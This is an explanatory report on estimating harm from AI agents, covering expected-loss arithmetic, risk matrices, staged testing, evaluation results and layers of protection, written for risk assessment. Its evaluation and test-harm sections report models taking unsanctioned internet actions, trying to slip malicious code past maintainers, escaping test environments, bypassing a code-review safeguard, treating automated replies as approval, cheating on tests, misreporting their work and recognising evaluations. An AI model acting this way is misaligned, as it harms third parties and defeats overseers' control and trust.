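All the numbers in this example are invented. The refund agent now works for a wholesaler, where claims are fewer but larger. It handles 10,000 tasks a year, takes 50 steps in each, and has a hazard of 1 in 10,000 per step.

The probability of at least one harmful action in a task is 1 − 0.9999^50, or about 0.5%. Over 10,000 tasks a year, that is about 50 harmful actions. If 2% of them get past the barriers, the wholesaler suffers about one loss a year. At a mean of $20,000 per loss, the expected loss is about $20,000 a year, or $2 per task.

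The table shows what happens if one number changes and the rest stay the same.

| Change | Harmful actions a year | Losses a year | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 1 | $20,000 |
| Hazard of 1 in 20,000 | 25 | 0.5 | $10,000 |
| Hazard of 1 in 1,000 | 490 | 10 | $195,000 |
| 100 steps per task | 100 | 2 | $40,000 |
| 1% get past the barriers | 50 | 0.5 | $10,000 |
| 10% get past the barriers | 50 | 5 | $100,000 |
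| The barriers stop nothing | 50 | 50 | $1 million |

As long as the hazard is small, all factors affect the loss equally, so halving the hazard, the number of steps or the share that gets past the barriers halves the loss. The factors differ in how far each might be from its assumed value and how easily someone can change it.

By that standard, the barriers matter most in this example. If they fail completely, the loss is 50 times as large. If they stop 90% of harmful actions instead of 98%, five times as many get through. The estimate of the hazard could also be wrong by a factor of ten, particularly if nobody has watched the agent for long. The number of steps is the easiest to know because the operator can count them. Splitting a task of 50 steps into two tasks of 25 helps only if someone reviews the work in between, since the agent still takes 500,000 steps a year.

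Srivastava and Sah argue that an organisation should spend wherever another dollar reduces expected loss the most. They believe organisations now spend too much on improving models and too little on oversight, but they offer no data for this. In their calculation for Knight Capital, better oversight would have cut the loss by 83% and better testing by 90%, but both results depend on values they chose.

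The formula also undercounts harmful actions when the hazard is high, because it counts each task only once. With a hazard of 1 in 100, about 3,950 tasks a year would contain at least one harmful action, but the agent would take about 5,000 harmful actions because some tasks would contain several. If each action can cause a separate loss, the assessor should multiply the hazard by the total number of steps instead. The figure of "about one loss a year" is also an average. If losses occur independently, more than a third of years will pass without any, and about a quarter will bring two or more. A single loss might also be far larger than $20,000.

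### Per step, per task or per year

The wholesaler could truthfully say that the agent takes a harmful action in one step out of 10,000, that it causes a loss in about one task out of 10,000, or that it has a 63% chance of causing at least one loss within a year. Only the last figure sounds alarming, although all three follow from the same assumptions.

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that the Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but doesn't say what the probability refers to. They compare this ambiguity to a forecast of a 40% chance of rain, which could mean that it rains on 40% of such days or that it will rain for 40% of the day. A single interaction with an AI system is usually unlikely to cause harm, but it may be close to certain that some interaction during the year will, and many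 slight harms can add up to a serious one.

The Act leaves some assessments to the companies that build or use the systems, and these companies have a reason to choose the unit that gives the lowest number. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking". A company could also avoid collecting data and then report that it has observed no harm, which makes the risk zero under one interpretation of probability. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. Srivastava asks only that every rate be reported with its unit and a statement of what it is a rate of. For the refund agent, reporting both a rate per task and a rate per year would prevent most misunderstandings.

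### Factors that rise together

The calculation for the refund agent assumed the same hazard, share for the barriers and mean loss in every task, but an attack changes all three at once. A fraudster who plants instructions in a complaint makes a harmful action more likely, may delay its detection, and will try to get a large payment.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40 of the 50 harmful actions are ordinary mistakes and 10 come from attacks. The barriers let through 2% of the mistakes, at a mean loss of $20,000, and half of the attacks, at a mean loss of $50,000. The mistakes then cost $16,000 a year and the attacks $250,000, for a total of $266,000. If the wholesaler had tested its barriers only on ordinary mistakes and assumed that all 50 actions were like them, it would have expected to lose only $20,000 a year.

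Banks call this problem *wrong-way risk*, where a borrower owes most when it is least able to pay. Nagaraj and Lee simulated it for an agent that deals with customers, using 500,000 sessions of 12 steps, with an attacker present in 3% of them. During an attack, the hazard per step for financial harm rose from 0.4% to 18%, the recoverable share fell from 85% to 25%, and the blast radius grew two and a half times. Multiplying the averages of the factors gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the average loss in the simulation was $1,775.

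The size of that gap depends entirely on made-up parameters, but its direction does not. Whenever the factors rise together, multiplying their separate averages gives too low a result. If staff instead check the largest payments most carefully, the product will be too high.

The identity in R-BED still holds, because each factor in it already depends on the one before it. P(harm given failure) is the share of actual failures, including those caused by attacks, that lead to harm, which is 11.6% in the example, not 2%. The mistake is filling in the factors with numbers from different conditions. The simplest remedy is to calculate the expected harm from ordinary mistakes and from attacks separately, then add the results. Averages can be added this way even if the causes are connected, as long as no loss is counted twice.

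### Harm without a failure

If the medication agent renews every drug exactly according to its rules, its failure rate is zero, and so is the expected harm in the equation. But patients who no longer need an appointment to get their drugs may see a doctor less often, and miss the chance that the doctor might notice a new illness. Some of them would be harmed even though the agent never failed.

When an agent causes harm by behaving as intended, Srivastava uses a shorter equation that multiplies the probability of that harm by its mean severity. The evidence has to come from what happens to patients, because testing whether the agent follows its rules would not reveal this kind of harm. In his worked example, an invented refund agent, he has no data on the harm done by the refund policy itself, so he records that there is no estimate.

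A third equation gives the expected loss from misuse as the probability that someone tries, times the probability that the attempt succeeds despite the barriers, times the mean severity of a success. The probability that someone tries is the least dependable of the three, because people respond to the system. A refund agent that has had no fraudsters among its users may have hundreds in the week after someone publishes a trick that works, so an estimate from last year's attempts can quickly go out of date.

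### Why scores should not be multiplied

Many organisations score each hazard from 1 to 5 for frequency and again for severity, instead of estimating probabilities or losses. They then look up the combination in a coloured grid called a *risk matrix*. Some multiply the two scores. But the scores are *ordinal*, which means they show order but not how far apart things are, so multiplying them can rank hazards in the wrong order.

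In the following invented scale, each score stands for ten times as much as the one below it.

| Score | Frequency | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Once in 100 years | $100 |
| 2 | Once in 10 years | $1,000 |
| 3 | Once a year | $10,000 |
| 4 | 10 times a year | $100,000 |
| 5 | 100 times a year | $1 million |

An error that happens once a year and costs $1,000 scores 3 × 2 = 6, while one that happens 100 times a year and costs $100 each time scores 5 × 1 = 5. The second costs $10,000 a year, ten times as much as the first, but gets the lower score. Such a scale would underrate an agent that makes many small mistakes quickly.

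The best-known critique, Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. It can give very different risks the same rating, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one. If the frequent hazards are mild and the severe ones rare, the matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. That pattern is common, because people work hardest to prevent the worst accidents. A review of 30 oil and gas papers that recommended matrices, summarised by the Society of Petroleum Engineers, also reported that changing the scoring scheme can reverse the ranking. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) concludes that assessors should use real quantities and probability distributions instead.

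It is less clear how much harm this does in practice. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested a matrix on twelve infections that patients in Canada could catch from donated blood. The frequent infections were indeed mostly mild, and the "low" category covered risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, as Cox would have predicted. But the matrix never put a real infection in a lower category than one that posed a smaller risk. The researchers found such reversals only in artificial cases they generated. This was not a very strict test, because their measure of true risk itself relied on judged severities. They advise using matrices to inform decisions but not to determine them.

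Scoring can also be the better choice where data are missing. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Harmonics* that the curators of a public database of AI incidents often give the same incident different severity ratings. If experts cannot agree on a number, a ranking may be better than an exact-looking dollar figure, because they only have to judge which of two harms is worse. Their method ranks types of harm across many reported incidents, and the rankings stayed stable when they changed the set of annotations. These rankings help a regulator decide what to look at first, but they do not estimate what a particular agent will do in a particular hospital.

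Gasiola and colleagues suggest another use for rough scales. An assessor can judge severity first and pay for probability estimates only where the harm could be serious. This also protects against a weakness of expected harm, which can make a very unlikely catastrophe look like a minor risk.

Anyone who publishes such scores should say where they come from. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates the severity of agent failures by how far the harm could reach, whether anyone could reverse it, how autonomous the agent was and how easily someone would notice in time. It states that these ratings are illustrative judgements and have not been empirically validated.

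A calculation can use severity categories without multiplying scores. Srivastava replaces the mean severity with the probability that the harm reaches a stated level. For the medication agent, one could multiply the probability of a wrong renewal by the probability that it harms the patient, and then by the probability that the harm is bad enough for a hospital stay. This gives the probability of a hospital stay per renewal, without anyone having to decide how many rashes are as bad as one night in hospital.

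### Deaths, privacy and money

An agent can cause several kinds of harm, and their total in dollars depends on the dollar value given to each kind. Suppose the medication agent causes, on average, one death in 1,000 years, 20 leaked health records a year and $30,000 a year in wasted drugs. If a death counts as $10 million and a leaked record as $400, the total is $48,000 a year. If a leaked record counts as $10,000 instead, the total for the same agent is $240,000 a year.

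A leaked record has no market price. Courts do sometimes set a sum, and Gasiola and colleagues cite a case in which an EU court awarded €400 to a person whose data the European Commission had transferred unlawfully. But in assessing the likely effects of the AI Act, the Commission said that the impact on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least not in money. Nagaraj and Lee object that a fixed exchange rate between kinds of harm "hides a value judgement inside a constant," so they give each kind its own number. Srivastava likewise records consequences in twelve categories, including physical safety, privacy and financial loss, and does not convert the non-financial ones into money to add them up.

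A single total would hide who bears the harm. The clinic or its insurer pays for wasted drugs, while patients bear the harm from leaked records and deaths. It would also hide which safeguard is needed, because money set aside for losses can replace the drugs but cannot make a leaked record secret again. If a clinic has decided that the agent must never send one patient's record to another, no saving on staff should override that rule, but a single total would always allow a large enough saving to do so.

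There is still a serious argument for pricing harms, because a clinic that can afford only one improvement must choose between preventing more leaks and preventing more injuries, and its choice implies a rate of exchange even if nobody writes it down. Separate estimates don't remove that choice, but they let others see it, and a patient or regulator who would weigh the harms differently can use them to work out a different answer.

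## How often will the agent act harmfully, and can tests show it?

To calculate expected harm, an assessor needs to know the share of tasks in which the agent takes a harmful action. Nobody can look this up for a new agent or deduce it from the model's design, so testers have to run the agent many times and count the tasks in which it happens. They can do this in five stages, starting where mistakes are harmless and moving towards real work. Each stage is usually more realistic than the one before but allows fewer runs.

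### From emulated tools to a live trial

Testing starts with *emulated tools*. The agent calls what appear to be its usual tools, but a program or another language model makes up the replies. Testers can give the refund agent thousands of invented complaints in a day, including fraudulent ones, and record every payment it orders without moving any money. This shows which tools the agent calls, in what order and for what amounts, but not what would have happened afterwards. A poor emulator may also give replies that the real payment service never would. The method mainly requires computing time and the work of writing varied complaints and checking what the agent did with them.

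A *simulator* also calculates how the world responds. If the waterworks agent lowers the chlorine dose, the simulator calculates how much chlorine will be left at the far end of the pipes some hours later. A *digital twin* is a simulator that engineers keep matched to one plant, using data from its sensors. Both can reveal harm that builds up slowly or comes from several changes that each look reasonable, but they can't reveal anything their builders left out, such as a valve that sticks or an operator who has learned to ignore an alarm. Engineers also have to check the simulator against the plant's records, which contain the least data on the emergencies that matter most.

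With *hardware in the loop*, testers connect the agent to real equipment, such as the chlorine pump's controller, and simulate the water. They can check whether the controller refuses a dose outside its band and what happens if a message arrives late or a cable comes loose, but not how the whole plant or its staff would react. Testers can't speed up real equipment, so 3,000 one-hour tests would occupy a rig for 125 days. For the refund and medication agents, testers can do something similar with a test version of the payment or pharmacy service.

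In *shadow operation*, the agent works on live data, but software records its actions instead of carrying them out. At the clinic, staff would go on renewing prescriptions as before, and someone would compare their decisions with the medication agent's. This is the first stage that tests the agent on the real mix of patients, incomplete records and badly worded requests. Staff can be wrong too, so an expert has to judge the cases where they and the agent disagree, as well as a sample of those where they agree, and that review is the main cost.

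Shadow operation doesn't test how an agent handles the results of its own actions. If the waterworks agent would have raised the chlorine dose but the operator left it alone, every later reading reflects the operator's choice. Shadow operation also carries some risk, because an agent that reads real health records could leak them.

In a *limited live trial*, the agent acts on a small number of real tasks, under tight limits and with people watching closely. Only this stage shows whether patients take the drugs, customers dispute the refunds and staff respond to the alarms. Any harm the agent causes in the trial is real, so the organisation should begin with actions it can reverse. A small trial is also unlikely to reveal a rare failure.

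### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the refund agent completes 3,000 test tasks without a harmful action. Its true rate of harmful actions could still be above zero, because it may have been lucky. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent tasks all go well is (1−p)^n. The *95% upper bound* is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1−p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n

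Srivastava's exact figures are 29 clean trials to support a rate below 1 in 10, 299 for 1 in 100, and 2,995 for 1 in 1,000. By the same formula, 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. In each case, if the true rate were any higher than the stated limit, a clean record of that length would occur less than 5% of the time.

For an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a year, a rate "below 1 in 1,000" still allows up to ten harmful actions a year. In Utah's pilot, if the first 250 patients had one renewal each and physicians found none harmful, the rate of harmful renewals could still be as high as 1.2%. If they also found none among the next 1,000 patients, it could still be as high as 0.24%.

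If one run fails, testers need about 4,700 runs in total to support a failure rate "below 1 in 1,000", and if two fail, they need about 6,300. They can't repair the fault and keep the other results, because the repaired agent is a different configuration. Srivastava would also have them set the acceptable rate before testing, so that nobody can choose a more lenient one afterward to make the claim pass. If the upper bound on the failure rate exceeds the acceptable rate, the claim remains unresolved.

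Time is often the main limit on testing. A clinic that handles 40 renewals a day would need 75 working days of shadow operation to collect 3,000 cases, and about three years to collect 30,000. Models don't stay the same for that long. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and published safety results for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

All these figures hold only if the runs are independent and come from the same mix of tasks as the real work. Suppose testers write 100 complaints and run each 30 times. If the agent always handles a given complaint the same way, they have in effect tested only 100 cases, and the upper bound is 3%, not 0.1%. Usually the repeated runs are only partly correlated, and the bound falls between these two figures. To adjust for this, statisticians divide the number of runs by 1 + (m−1)r, where m is the number of runs per scenario and r is the correlation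 between those runs' outcomes. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 shrinks 3,000 runs to the equivalent of about 770 and raises the bound to about 0.4%, so testers learn more from running new scenarios than from repeating old ones.

Repeated runs show how consistently an agent behaves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran cyber security challenges 122 times with seven models in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. A single run of Mythos 5 would probably have shown nothing wrong. The runs weren't fully independent, though, because one agent left public messages and instructions that later agents found and used.

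### Why a rate under attack is different

Tests with an attacker measure how often attacks succeed, not how often the agent will cause harm in ordinary use. The security firm Gray Swan tried to redirect GPT-6 Astra with instructions hidden in the material it was working on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, estimates from 1,810 selected attacks that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time. The figure was 27.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

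If ten such attackers a year targeted the refund agent, about one would succeed, and if 1,000 did, about 85 would. The test doesn't measure how many will try. The success rate also depends on how many attempts each attacker makes. If every attempt were equally likely to work, 8.5% over 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt, so a company could make the same agent look 14 times safer by reporting the rate per attempt. In practice, some scenarios are probably much easier to attack than others, and attackers will look for those.

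### What recent evaluations measured

GPT-6 Astra is a useful example because several teams tested it for harmful actions in very different ways. The results in the table come from OpenAI, except the last row, which comes from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

| Test | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
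| Replayed coding tasks | A serious action the user would object to | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Labelling data for a simulated study | False labels | 36% | 0.17% |
| Office tasks with traps | Any of several unwanted outcomes, such as an unauthorised payment | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Office tasks after a warning or refusal | Looking for a way around it | 64% | 19% |
| Simulated hacking challenge | A completed attack on outside software | 6.3% | 29.2% |

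One model's rate of harmful action ranges from less than 0.1% to almost 30% across the tests, and the model that is safer in four of the tests is more dangerous in the fifth. An agent has no single rate of harmful action, so the assessor has to judge which test most resembles the agent's future work.

The office tasks with traps are the tests closest to the refund agent's work. They use realistic email, browser and sales software, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, but each can be completed safely. Without further instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests. When the testers added a policy telling it when to ask the user for confirmation, the rate fell to 7.4%. With the same policy, GPT-6 Astra's rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. The tasks were designed to cause mistakes, so an agent should make fewer when handling ordinary complaints,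 but these results aren't enough to calculate how many fewer.

The replayed coding tasks resemble everyday use more closely. OpenAI took 54,218 real tasks from its own staff, removed the last turn of each conversation and had GPT-6 Astra write a new one. Another language model simulated the tools, and a monitor checked the result for misaligned behaviour. The monitor raised 34 serious flags, or about one per 1,600 tasks. In one case, the model altered a safeguard that allowed only reviewed code to go live, in order to get an emergency change through.

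With so many tasks, chance adds little uncertainty, and the 95% upper bound is only about 0.083%. But a bigger sample doesn't correct for failures the monitor missed, or for the difference between OpenAI's programmers and other users. OpenAI therefore treats the result as extra evidence about its internal use, not as a direct measure of safety elsewhere.

The data-labelling test shows how much the wording of a task can matter. The safety organisation Apollo Research found false labels in 17 of 10,000 runs with GPT-6 Astra, but none in 20,000 runs when the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. The second result supports a rate below 0.015%, but only for instructions that include the explanation, since the rate without it was more than ten times as high.

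### The simulated supply-chain attacks

AISI designed the hacking challenge in the last row and published its results on 28 September 2026. The challenge tested whether a model would attack outside software that other people depend on, known as a *supply-chain attack*. The model received a difficult cyber security task on which earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Language models simulated all the tools, so the attacks could not reach real systems. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 never did, although Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* notes that AISI tested it on a smaller set.

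AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, so the 29.2% result describes the model without one of its main safeguards, on a hard hacking task with a tempting shortcut. It doesn't show how often the model would attack during ordinary tasks, or that a refund agent built on it would attack anyone. AISI does consider it possible that the model could attempt such behaviour outside a simulation. An assessor therefore has reason to add the harmful action to the list of hazards, but not to use 29.2% as its probability.

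Even within the simulation, the rate depended heavily on the instructions. OpenAI's system card, published a few weeks earlier, reports the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the task didn't mention whether using the internet was allowed. That is well below 29.2%, perhaps because the two figures come from different versions or subsets of the test. When the instructions ruled the internet out more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. Clear instructions evidently help, but they didn't eliminate the attacks, and given so few runs the true rate could be as high as 1.3%.

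Help Net Security also reports that GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and the model sometimes took this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A company that plans to rely on its agent asking first should test what the agent does when the answer is unclear or never comes.

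Other models also break rules during tests. AISI reported in July that every model it tested tried to cheat at least sometimes on its cyber evaluations, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI counted as cheating any prohibited or out-of-scope action taken to reach the goal, and put the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6%.

### Agents that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Testers look for signs of this recognition in the *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts. In Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra, 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest included a statement that the model might be under evaluation. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because the model showed so much awareness of being tested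 and there was so little time for testing.

Models seemed aware of being tested less often in OpenAI's replay of real tasks. OpenAI had promoted this method in June 2026 partly because models were less likely to recognise it as an evaluation, according to AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026). Even so, GPT-6 Astra showed signs of awareness in 9.6% of replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model showed these signs, GPT-6 Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than its predecessor.

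This is fairly good evidence that awareness alone didn't produce the improvement, but it depends on the model writing down what it has noticed. Financial Express reports that GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to alter its chain of thought in 60.9% of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model can alter its chain of thought, the text is a less reliable guide to what the model has noticed, so the published rates of awareness may be too low. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether four earlier models could distinguish evaluation from deployment, and also whether they tended to do so. A model may be able to tell the two apart without ever mentioning it.

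A model's awareness that it may be in a test can bias the result in either direction. It might look too safe because it follows the rules when it expects to be graded, or too dangerous because it attacks after concluding that nothing is real. GPT-6 Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was a simulation and sometimes spotted real inaccuracies, so AISI calls this simulation awareness the main limitation of its results. An agent that does harm only when it thinks nothing is real could still do real harm by mistaking a real system for a simulation. Models from other companies have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of scope.

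Hiding the signs of a test is difficult. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which an agent inside an isolated environment identified the institute by name, worked out who was probably operating the agent and reconstructed some of the institute's recent research. The problem appears to be growing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, though the two had similar results on most alignment tests.

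Shadow operation helps because the data are real, but the agent might still detect that it is being tested. The medication agent, for example, might notice that the renewals it sent last week never appeared in any patient's record. Live trials have the fewest such clues, which is another reason to keep counting harmful actions after the agent starts work.

### Scenarios unlike the job

A test can also mislead even when the agent does not detect that it is being tested. A recent example is Zero Energy, AISI's simulated company network. In results published in December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra gained control of its target in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many differences between the simulation and a real company. The network was small, it had no real users or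 cloud services, and nobody responded to the attack. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

The experiment measured what the models could do when told to attack, which an assessor could mistake for what they would do when told to issue refunds. The results are still relevant to the worst case because they indicate what an intruder might achieve with such a model. They also give a rough idea of what it costs to test long tasks. A successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15 hours and cost $168, so 3,000 similar runs would cost about $500,000.

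For a particular agent, the best protection is to draw test cases from the organisation's own records. A wholesaler could replay last year's complaints, and a waterworks could replay last winter's sensor data. The assessor should then add cases that ordinary records lack, such as floods, system failures and fraud, and report those results separately. Even a careful replay covers only past events. Customers will write differently once they know that software reads their complaints, and AISI warns that information from earlier incidents doesn't help testers find kinds of failure that no previous model has shown.

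Failures in a test are therefore easier to interpret than successes. A single harmful action proves that the agent can take it in at least one setting, but after any number of clean runs the agent could still act harmfully in a setting that wasn't tested. OpenAI seems to have reasoned this way about GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the company scrapped the planned October release after internal tests in which the model continued tasks without permission and misreported what it had done. OpenAI didn't need to know how often customers would have encountered the problem to make that decision.

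To estimate how often the agent will make ordinary mistakes, an assessor should normally use the upper bound from shadow operation on the organisation's own tasks. Attack tests should be used separately, to estimate harm from attacks. Ruling out a rate of one action that could kill someone in every 100,000 tasks would take about 300,000 independent runs without one, and few organisations could collect that many before the model changed. The estimate then has to depend on barriers, which testing the agent's behaviour can't replace.

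### Harm done by testing

In 2026, tests of AI agents caused some of the harm they were meant to prevent. In July, autonomous agents broke out of an internal cyber security evaluation at OpenAI and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during its own evaluations. A configuration error had left a test environment run by another company connected to the open internet.

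AISI's incident came to light in the same week. In the ten runs mentioned earlier, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempt to deceive the maintainers of a public software project into accepting malicious code. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards, which it describes as common practice at the time. On 4 August a second independent tester also reported incidents involving outside systems, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

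Test containment must first ensure that the agent can't reach anything real. AISI now requires a specific justification before it allows internet access, and it argues that containment should hold even if the model tries to get out. An organisation testing a refund agent needs a payment service that can't move money, invented customers, and passwords that work only in the test. If a contractor runs the test, the organisation should check these safeguards itself, given what happened to Anthropic.

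Someone must also watch the test as it runs and be able to stop it quickly. The unsanctioned behaviour in AISI's tests began on 25 July, but staff only discovered it on 28 July, through general security monitoring. They stopped every run within an hour of discovering it. In a training run on 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert 15 minutes after an agent got around a block on internet access, but according to Mint, the run continued for about two and a half more hours. OpenAI had already extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation of Astra agents in August, and promised outside testers recommended security controls.

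The task can make a test more dangerous. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't succeed without going out of bounds, although agents also misbehaved when the instructions were correct. AISI now checks that each task has a legitimate solution. Real work includes impossible tasks, so testers may still want to know how an agent responds to them, but they should test this in a fully closed environment.

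Containment makes tests less realistic, and an agent that finds all its actions blocked has another clue that it is being tested. No compromise between containment and realism is perfect, but the order of the stages helps. Testers can learn how the agent behaves with emulated tools, where it can't cause real damage, before they connect it to live data. Before shadow operation, they should also check that the block on its actions works. If that block fails at the clinic, the medication agent will send real prescriptions without anyone realising.

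## How much harm do limits, alarms and human approval prevent?

Chemical engineers faced this question long before AI agents existed. Explosions are too rare for them to measure how often a plant's barriers all fail at once, so they estimate how often each barrier fails and combine the results. Their usual method is *layer of protection analysis* (LOPA). According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, a book published in 2001 set out the method, and later guidelines help engineers choose the numbers.

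### Layer of protection analysis

A LOPA covers one accident scenario at a time. The engineer estimates how often an *initiating event* happens, such as a pump running too fast, and then gives each barrier a *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it doesn't work when the plant needs it. Multiplying them gives the frequency of the accident:

accidents per year = initiating events per year × P(barrier 1 fails) × P(barrier 2 fails) × …

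For an agent, the initiating event is a harmful action. Multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities gives the share of harmful actions that get past all of them.

AIChE's *Guidelines for Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers in Layers of Protection Analysis* describes layers of protection analysis (LOPA) as an order-of-magnitude estimate with fairly reproducible results, which plants use to decide how reliable a safety function must be. After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, a task group suggested LOPA as a more consistent way to assess the risk of overfilling tanks, according to *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). But when HSE asked 15 similar sites to carry out a LOPA, the results were inconsistent enough to concern it.

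The consultancy Primatech says a barrier can be credited in the calculation only if it is at least effective, independent and auditable, and warns that mistakes in applying these conditions are common. According to *Introduction To Layer Of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*, an effective barrier detects the problem, responds in time and has enough capacity to prevent the harm. An independent barrier still works after the initiating event has occurred and other credited barriers have failed. An auditable barrier leaves evidence that others can check, such as test records.

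Srivastava proposes four levels of assurance for a barrier. At the first, the barrier exists. At the second, someone has reviewed its design and confirmed that the model cannot bypass it. At the third, it has also met a target, fixed in advance, in tests that challenge it. At the fourth, an independent party has verified the results. Where the harm could be serious or irreversible, Srivastava would give no credit to a barrier without test results.

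Small tests of a barrier justify a lower estimate of the harm it prevents than their raw results suggest. In an invented example, 12 of 40 failures cause harm without the barrier, and 1 of 80 failures causes harm with it. The barrier appears to prevent about 96% of the harm. But if the assessor compares the highest plausible rate with the barrier to the lowest plausible rate without it, the tests support a reduction of only 59%.

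### The waterworks agent

Suppose the waterworks agent orders a dangerous overdose of chlorine once a year. There are three barriers, and all their numbers are illustrative. A hardwired trip with its own flow meter stops the chlorine pump if the flow is too high, and fails 1 time in 100. An alarm on a chlorine sensor alerts an operator, who closes a valve but fails to do so in time in 1 case out of 10. A mechanical stop on the pump physically limits the dose, and fails 1 time in 100. If the barriers are independent, an overdose reaches the town once in 100,000 years on average:

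1 × 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/100,000 per year

Suppose the agent ordered the overdose because the chlorine sensor was reading too low. The alarm uses the same sensor, so it doesn't sound and the operator has no reason to act. The alarm no longer counts as protection, and the frequency rises to 1 in 10,000 a year. In a presentation on LOPA, HSE (2016) asked what happens if the operator relies on a sensor that belongs to the control system.

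The alarm would still work if the sensor was accurate and the agent had misread a unit in its instructions. Primatech says more generally that a safeguard can count in one scenario and not in another. The assessor therefore has to calculate the risk from each cause separately and add the results. If half of the overdose commands come from a bad sensor and half from misread instructions, the total is about 1 in 18,000 a year.

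The trip also prevents less harm if the agent can change its setting. A plant might allow this so that the agent can adjust the trip when demand for water changes. An agent trying to raise the dose might then raise the trip's setting first, simply because the trip would block the higher dose.

| Situation | Barriers that earn credit | Overdoses reaching the town |
|---|---|---|
| All three barriers are independent | Trip, operator, mechanical stop | 1 in 100,000 a year |
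| The alarm uses the sensor that misled the agent | Trip, mechanical stop | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| The agent can also change the trip's setting | Mechanical stop | 1 in 100 a year |

The last row assumes that the agent always disables the trip, but the result is poor even if it does so only occasionally. If it raises the setting in 1 overdose out of 10, the trip fails in about 11% of cases instead of 1%, and the frequency rises to about 1 in 900 a year. The remedy is to prevent the agent from changing the setting. For software, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly advise organisations to stop agents from modifying their own privileges.

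### Barriers that fail together

The calculation multiplies the failure probabilities, which is correct only if the barriers fail independently. Without evidence of that, Srivastava uses bounds that hold however the failures are related. The barriers can all fail together no more often than the most reliable one fails. For the waterworks agent, the overdose could therefore reach the town as often as once in 100 years, which is 1,000 times the rate calculated by assuming independence, even though each barrier's own failure rate is the same.

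The true figure usually lies in between. For example, if the same technician set both the trip and the mechanical stop using the wrong strength for the chlorine solution, both would allow too much chlorine. If shared causes like this account for only 1 in 20 of each barrier's failures, the two fail together about 6 times in 10,000, compared with once in 10,000 if they failed independently. Making the trip ten times more reliable in other respects would hardly help, because the shared cause would remain.

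Engineers can reduce common-cause failures by using different sensors, power supplies, suppliers and staff for each barrier, and can test the barriers with one disabled. HSE still considers LOPA poorly suited to complex systems, where many failures depend on each other. An agent that can use many tools adds such dependencies, since a single misunderstanding can affect several pieces of equipment at once. LOPA is therefore more trustworthy for a few simple barriers around the agent than for a long list of software checks that share the same data.

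### When human approval deserves credit

Many organisations rely on a person to approve an agent's riskier actions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Software outside the agent must also enforce the approval, because a model may treat an automated reply as permission, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes did.

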